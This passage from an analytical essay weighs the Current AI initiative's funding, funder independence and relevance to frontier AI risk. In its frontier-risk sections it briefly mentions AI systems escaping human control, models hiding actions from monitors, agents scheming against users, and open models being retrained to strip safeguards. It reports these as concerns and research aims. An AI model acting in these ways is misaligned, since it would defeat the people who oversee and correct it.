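A company that earns money from attention or subscriptions has little reason to tell people how long they have been chatting, so these features are a fair example of what a developer with different motives can build. But none of them requires a fully open model, so any developer could copy them now.

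The project announced a second version later in 2026, in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." A search found no figures for how many people use either version or how well either one answers. The one indirect hint about use is in Anchisi (2026), *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, which reports that the partnership with Proton is giving the Apertus researchers direct feedback from real-world use "for the first time". That was in September, two months after Alpha Chat's launch, so Alpha Chat had apparently not given them such feedback. Current AI and its partners run Alpha Chat separately from the Swiss universities, and may not have shared what they learned for privacy reasons.

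Seven weeks is fast, and Bdeir is right that it shows how many good open components already exist. But she also told MIT Solve that nobody can sell openness on its safety value alone, and that people need another reason to want the product. It is hard to say from current evidence what that reason would be for someone who already has a free commercial chatbot.

### Five hours of spending

The most common objection to Current AI is that it is too small. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives

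$740 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ $84 million an hour.

| Current AI's money | Equivalent time at the four companies' rate |
|---|---|
| First grants, $3.2 million | About 2 minutes |
| France's €100 million, or about $103 million | About 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Launch commitments, $400 million | Under 5 hours |
| Five-year target, $2.5 billion | About 30 hours |

Even this comparison overstates Current AI's relative size, because it sets several years of its funding against one year of the companies' spending. Spread over five years, $2.5 billion is $500 million a year, which the companies spend in about six hours.

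Tisné replies that data, not computing power, holds back public-interest AI, so Current AI does not need to match what companies spend on data centres. He is clearly right for some purposes. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) describes a programme that offers up to $250,000 for each African-language project and received more than 800 applications. The full $400 million would cover 1,600 grants of that size, about twice the number of applications. It would also cover the chip costs of about 30 training runs on the scale of the larger Apertus model, at roughly $13 million each. Very few organisations that work on neglected languages have ever had a budget that large.

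The reply works less well for the organisation that Bdeir is building. She wants a public option "available to anyone, for free". A dataset costs about the same to make however many people use it, but a chatbot costs money every time someone uses it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that serving one regular user costs $1 a month. Ten million users would cost $120 million a year. A hundred million would cost $1.2 billion a year, and the launch commitments would run out in four months. The better Alpha Chat becomes, the sooner Current AI will face this problem.

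Governments could get around this problem by hosting the service for their own citizens, or people could run models on their own machines, as with the device in India, where the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Current AI would then only supply free designs and software, which it can probably afford. But access would depend on a willing government or the price of a device, so not everyone would get it for free.

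Large companies also pay for data and tools. The Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, fund the LINGUA Africa programme. Current AI is therefore not the only funder in this cheaper field, and a large company could outspend it there with an hour's worth of the company's investment budget.

Bdeir rejects the comparison. "Scale is not always the measure," she told The Next Web, calling it the "Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about a language archive in the Amazon, which does its job if the community can use it. For the chatbot, though, her view is hard to reconcile with what she said at the session in India, that Current AI exists because the dominant companies operate at such a scale that a meaningful alternative has to be equally ambitious.

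### Google's money

Google is one of Current AI's core partners and also one of the dominant companies to which the charter's signatories want an alternative. It could influence Current AI without giving orders, because staff who hope for another donation may avoid projects that would annoy it. Outsiders would not find out about those projects, since nobody would have proposed them.

Bdeir responds that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", and so are not seeking a return. This means no shareholder can push Current AI to sell advertisements or close its code, but funders could still influence its agenda. Google could benefit from a donation without any financial return, for example through a better reputation with governments, early knowledge of a rival effort's plans, or open datasets for training its own models.

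Current AI's rules for handling such conflicts matter more than its funders' motives, but little is known about those rules. The search found no published policy on conflicts of interest, no account of who approves grants and no statement of whether funders may earmark their money. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that also takes corporate money, has been more open. Its *Transparency and Governance* says that it treats its main corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot tie to particular programmes, to avoid undue influence. Partners contribute to decisions but cannot individually dictate them. Written rules do not guarantee independence, but they let outsiders check whether an organisation follows them.

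The available information suggests that Current AI's leadership has close ties with its funders. Tisné founded Current AI while he was chief executive of the AI Collaborative and an envoy of France, both of which are core partners. By February 2026 he was Current AI's chair and still led the AI Collaborative. Because of these overlapping roles, someone else needs to be able to overrule him when Current AI's interests differ from those of its funders. Founders of new charities often have such roles, and there is no sign that he has misused his.

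Similar questions apply to smaller backers. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was a launch supporter and now has a deal with Current AI to build an open stack for Japanese and for communities that large models serve poorly. Hugging Face, another supporter, helped build Alpha Chat. Both are plausible choices on merit; Hugging Face, for example, hosts much of the world's open-source AI. But without published selection rules, outsiders cannot tell whether other companies had a fair chance.

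Current AI has not so far behaved like a captured organisation. It built its chatbot on Apertus rather than Google's Gemma models. Bdeir publicly accuses large technology companies of building multilingual models to expand their markets "regardless of consent or context". She also promotes openness to governments as protection against American political decisions that affect the companies they rely on, a message that is unlikely to please Google. But a prototype chatbot with no reported audience poses no threat to Google, so the company's tolerance has not yet been seriously tested. It would be if Current AI wanted to fund something that threatened Google's business, such as an audit of Google's products or a service that drew away many of its users.

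## Whether the initiative addresses frontier risk

Google also builds some of the most capable AI models, and many researchers worry about such models for reasons largely unrelated to market share. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models. The usual examples are large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system acting against their wishes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named all three when he presented the first International AI Safety Report in Paris a few days before the summit, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

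*The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* names no specific frontier risks. It reaffirms a commitment to prevent and mitigate "individual and collective harms, risks, threats and violations" that come from the "use and abuse of AI". Read generously, this covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. It fits loss of control less well, because in that case the harm comes from the system's own behaviour rather than from anyone's use of it.

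The words "safety", "security" and "frontier" do not appear in the charter. The governments set no limits on the most capable models and do not ask developers to test them before release. They come closest when they support human rights law and independent auditing tools. Both could be useful, but neither establishes how dangerous a model has to be before a developer should withhold it.

### How Paris changed the agenda

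Governments had been more specific at the two earlier summits. Transformer's *Leaked* quotes the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which France and other countries recognised "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks, and governments agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities or risks would be severe without safeguards. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The governments hoped to have proposals to consider before the Paris summit.

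The draft summit statement that Transformer obtained had no thresholds and no plan to develop any. The final version, which CNW (2025) published, commends the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there.

The change was at least partly deliberate. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The mood among other leaders had changed too. OpenAI executives said government leaders they met privately were more interested in attracting data centres than in safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

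CSIS notes that some side events dealt with loss of control. But *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that safety sessions were pushed offsite and that discussion of current harms was also muted. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute similarly complained that the summit statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". The summit therefore shifted attention from distant dangers mainly to economic opportunity, rather than to present harms.

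### What the critics were criticising

*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He said in a statement that "greater focus and urgency is needed on several topics": the need for democracies to keep their lead, the risks of AI, and the economic changes ahead. Frontier risk was therefore only part of his complaint.

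Bengio wrote on X that "AI poses major risks" on a timescale that requires world leaders to take them much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added. Before the summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had asked for "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm in an interview with Fichou (2025), *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*. He responded to the summit in the Financial Times by saying that "you cannot have innovation without safety".

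The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was the harshest of the four. He told Euronews that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards. His institute had urged countries not to sign the summit statement.

None of them mentioned the charter or Current AI in these remarks. Amodei and Bengio were judging the summit as a whole, Tegmark was criticizing the summit statement, and Russell was stating a general principle, so quoting them against Current AI goes beyond what they said. The closest thing to a safety advocate's verdict on the initiative came from Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, who called the planned Public Interest AI Platform "promising". He also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks, which is consistent with supporting the platform.

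Some observers approved of the new agenda. MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that fears of human extinction had distracted governments from real problems. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcome the move away from existential risk, but they think the summit missed an opportunity.

However, MacCarthy's argument does not work as a defense of the charter. His list of real problems includes chemical and biological weapons and new kinds of cyberattack, which he thinks developers have to manage in the model itself. The charter does not mention them. A government could find this omission strange even if it regarded loss of control as science fiction.

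### The charge of irrelevance

The critics' complaints suggest an argument against the initiative, even though none of them made it in full:

1. Frontier risk comes from the most capable models.
2. An organisation can reduce that risk only by changing how developers build, test or release those models.
3. Current AI does not build such models, and neither Current AI nor the charter restrains the companies that do.
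4. Therefore the initiative leaves frontier risk unchanged.

The third premise is basically true. Current AI's chatbot runs on Apertus, which is well behind the frontier, and the charter adds no new rules. The second premise is too narrow, because a society can also become harder to harm, for example by patching its software or detecting new pathogens sooner. Independent auditors can also find problems that regulators then force developers to fix. So the conclusion depends on whether Current AI funds such work.

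Even a sound version of the argument would not show that Current AI is a mistake, just as a literacy charity is not a mistake because it does nothing about floods. Leaving frontier risk unaddressed is a fault only if the initiative displaced something better. It probably did not take much money from safety work, but it may have taken attention. Governments were supposed to bring proposals on risk thresholds to Paris, but they launched a fund for public-interest AI.

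Leaving out the fund probably would not have produced an agreement on thresholds, though, since the United States refused to sign even a mild statement. Tegmark thinks countries declined to sign because the statement was weak. That may be partly right about the United Kingdom, which cited national security concerns, but it is hard to believe about the United States.

### The charge of harm

A more serious objection is that the initiative could increase frontier risk:

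1. The charter's signatories and Current AI promote open models.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.
3. Attackers use open models.
4. Therefore promoting open models helps attackers.

The charter gives some support to the first premise, since its signatories praise openness without making an exception for dangerous models. The second premise is true because a company can close a criminal's account on a commercial chatbot but has no control over a copy of a model on the criminal's own server.

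The third premise is plausible for the same reason. Criminals have an obvious motive to choose a model that no company can monitor or withdraw. Keeping models closed would not remove the danger, because criminals can also try to misuse a closed model through an ordinary account.

The conclusion does not follow for the models that Current AI uses now. A new open model helps an attacker only if it does something that existing free models do not. Apertus trails open-weight rivals in programming and multi-step tasks, the abilities an attacker would want most. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was approaching the performance of the leading American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An attacker who could download Kimi K3 would have little reason to choose Apertus.

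In July 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Apertus would fall into that category. The charter's signatories could have added a sentence distinguishing models with dangerous capabilities from those without.

The datasets look mostly harmless too. Recordings of African languages will not help anyone design a virus. They could help fraudsters produce convincing voices or messages in languages that fraud filters handle badly, which would harm the speakers, but this is not frontier risk. Biological data might be more dangerous. Current AI listed healthcare and science among its focus areas at the launch, and a dataset that linked the genes of viruses to how easily they spread would need much stricter controls than language recordings. There is no sign that Current AI has funded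 anything like that.

The objection would become stronger if the initiative succeeded. Some supporters of public AI want a fully open model that stays close to the best proprietary ones. Such a model would have many of the same dangerous abilities, and nobody could take back its weights once they were released. Current AI's general tools could also make stronger open models from other developers easier to use, though plenty of such tools exist without its help. A rule specifying which abilities would prevent an open release would be easy to write now, while no release decision depends on it.

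### Concentrated power as a danger

Supporters of Current AI can answer that control of AI by a few companies is itself a danger. Martin Tisné told Kahn that the market "could go either way", towards power concentrated in a few firms or towards wider access through open models. If hospitals, courts and ministries come to depend on two or three models, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. A model's owner could quietly favour its own interests, or a government could force the owner to cut off another country. People who depend on a company for their work are also poorly placed to oversee it.

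This is a good argument, since a powerful system under narrow control could do great harm even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. But having more developers at the frontier also creates more chances for one of them to be careless. Suppose each developer had a 2% chance, a figure invented for illustration, of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵), and with twenty it would be about 33%. The total would rise with the number of developers for any fixed risk above zero.

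Current AI avoids this problem by staying well below the frontier, but for the same reason it does little about concentrated power. Its chatbot has no reported audience, and its known grants don't affect who owns chips and data centres.

### The record on auditing and safety

Current AI could affect frontier risk most directly through public auditing, and its founders promised some. Its launch release listed "trust and safety, and AI auditing" among its focus areas, and Tisné planned grants for auditing models and datasets. He also argued that small models are easier to deploy safely because developers can more easily ensure they do not amplify biases.

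So far the results are modest. The Next Web reports that part of the first $3.2 million in grants went to tools for auditing AI systems, but it does not give the amount or describe what the tools test. One partner also contributed safety tools to Alpha Chat. A limited search found no Current AI grant or statement from 2025 or 2026 on testing frontier models for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks. Current AI publishes few details of its grants, so it may have funded such work without attracting notice.

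Its funders may also be supporting some of this work directly. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes grants for research on AI evaluation and auditing, and adds that the foundation's grantmaking contributes to its commitment to Current AI. If MacArthur counts its own grants towards that commitment, Current AI's list of grants leaves out some of the auditing work connected with the initiative, and some of the $400 million never passes through Current AI.

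"Auditing" covers very different jobs. An auditor of a welfare system might compare its error rates for different groups of claimants. A team evaluating a frontier model might spend weeks trying to get it to plan a cyberattack or hide its actions from a monitor. The team would need specialists, secure computers and the developer's cooperation before release. Tools for the welfare audit would be of little use in the frontier evaluation.

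Current AI's other work could help in two ways. First, researchers can search a fully open model's training data for the source of an unwanted behaviour, which they cannot do with a closed model. Second, because AI systems have safety problems in languages with little data, the African-language datasets could help evaluators check whether a frontier model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hausa. Both ideas are promising, but there is no evidence yet that anyone has used Current AI's projects in these ways.

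### A division of labour

Current AI's supporters can also argue that present harms deserve their own institution. The first grants fit this argument well. People whose language no AI system understands are losing out now, and would be even if every frontier model were perfectly safe. But the grants mostly concern people whom AI leaves out or whose data others take, and only the auditing tools are clearly aimed at systems that treat people badly.

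Current AI also does not have to do everything itself, because others work on frontier risk. MacCarthy reports that the UK and US AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and France returned to the subject with its Paris Call for AI safety and security in November 2026. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation among the backers of a separate fund for frontier safety. Two of these backers also fund Current AI as core partners.

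The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round. Among them, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect proteins designed to mimic biological threats. Critics of Paris wanted this work, and Current AI would gain little by copying it.

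The weakness of this division is that much of the AI Safety Fund's money comes from the companies whose models its grantees may need to criticise. Google also funds Current AI, but governments and several foundations back it too, so it could pay for frontier evaluations that no developer had sponsored. The AI Safety Fund's round averaged about $450,000 per grantee. A grant of that size would have used about a seventh of Current AI's first round and roughly 0.1% of its launch commitments.
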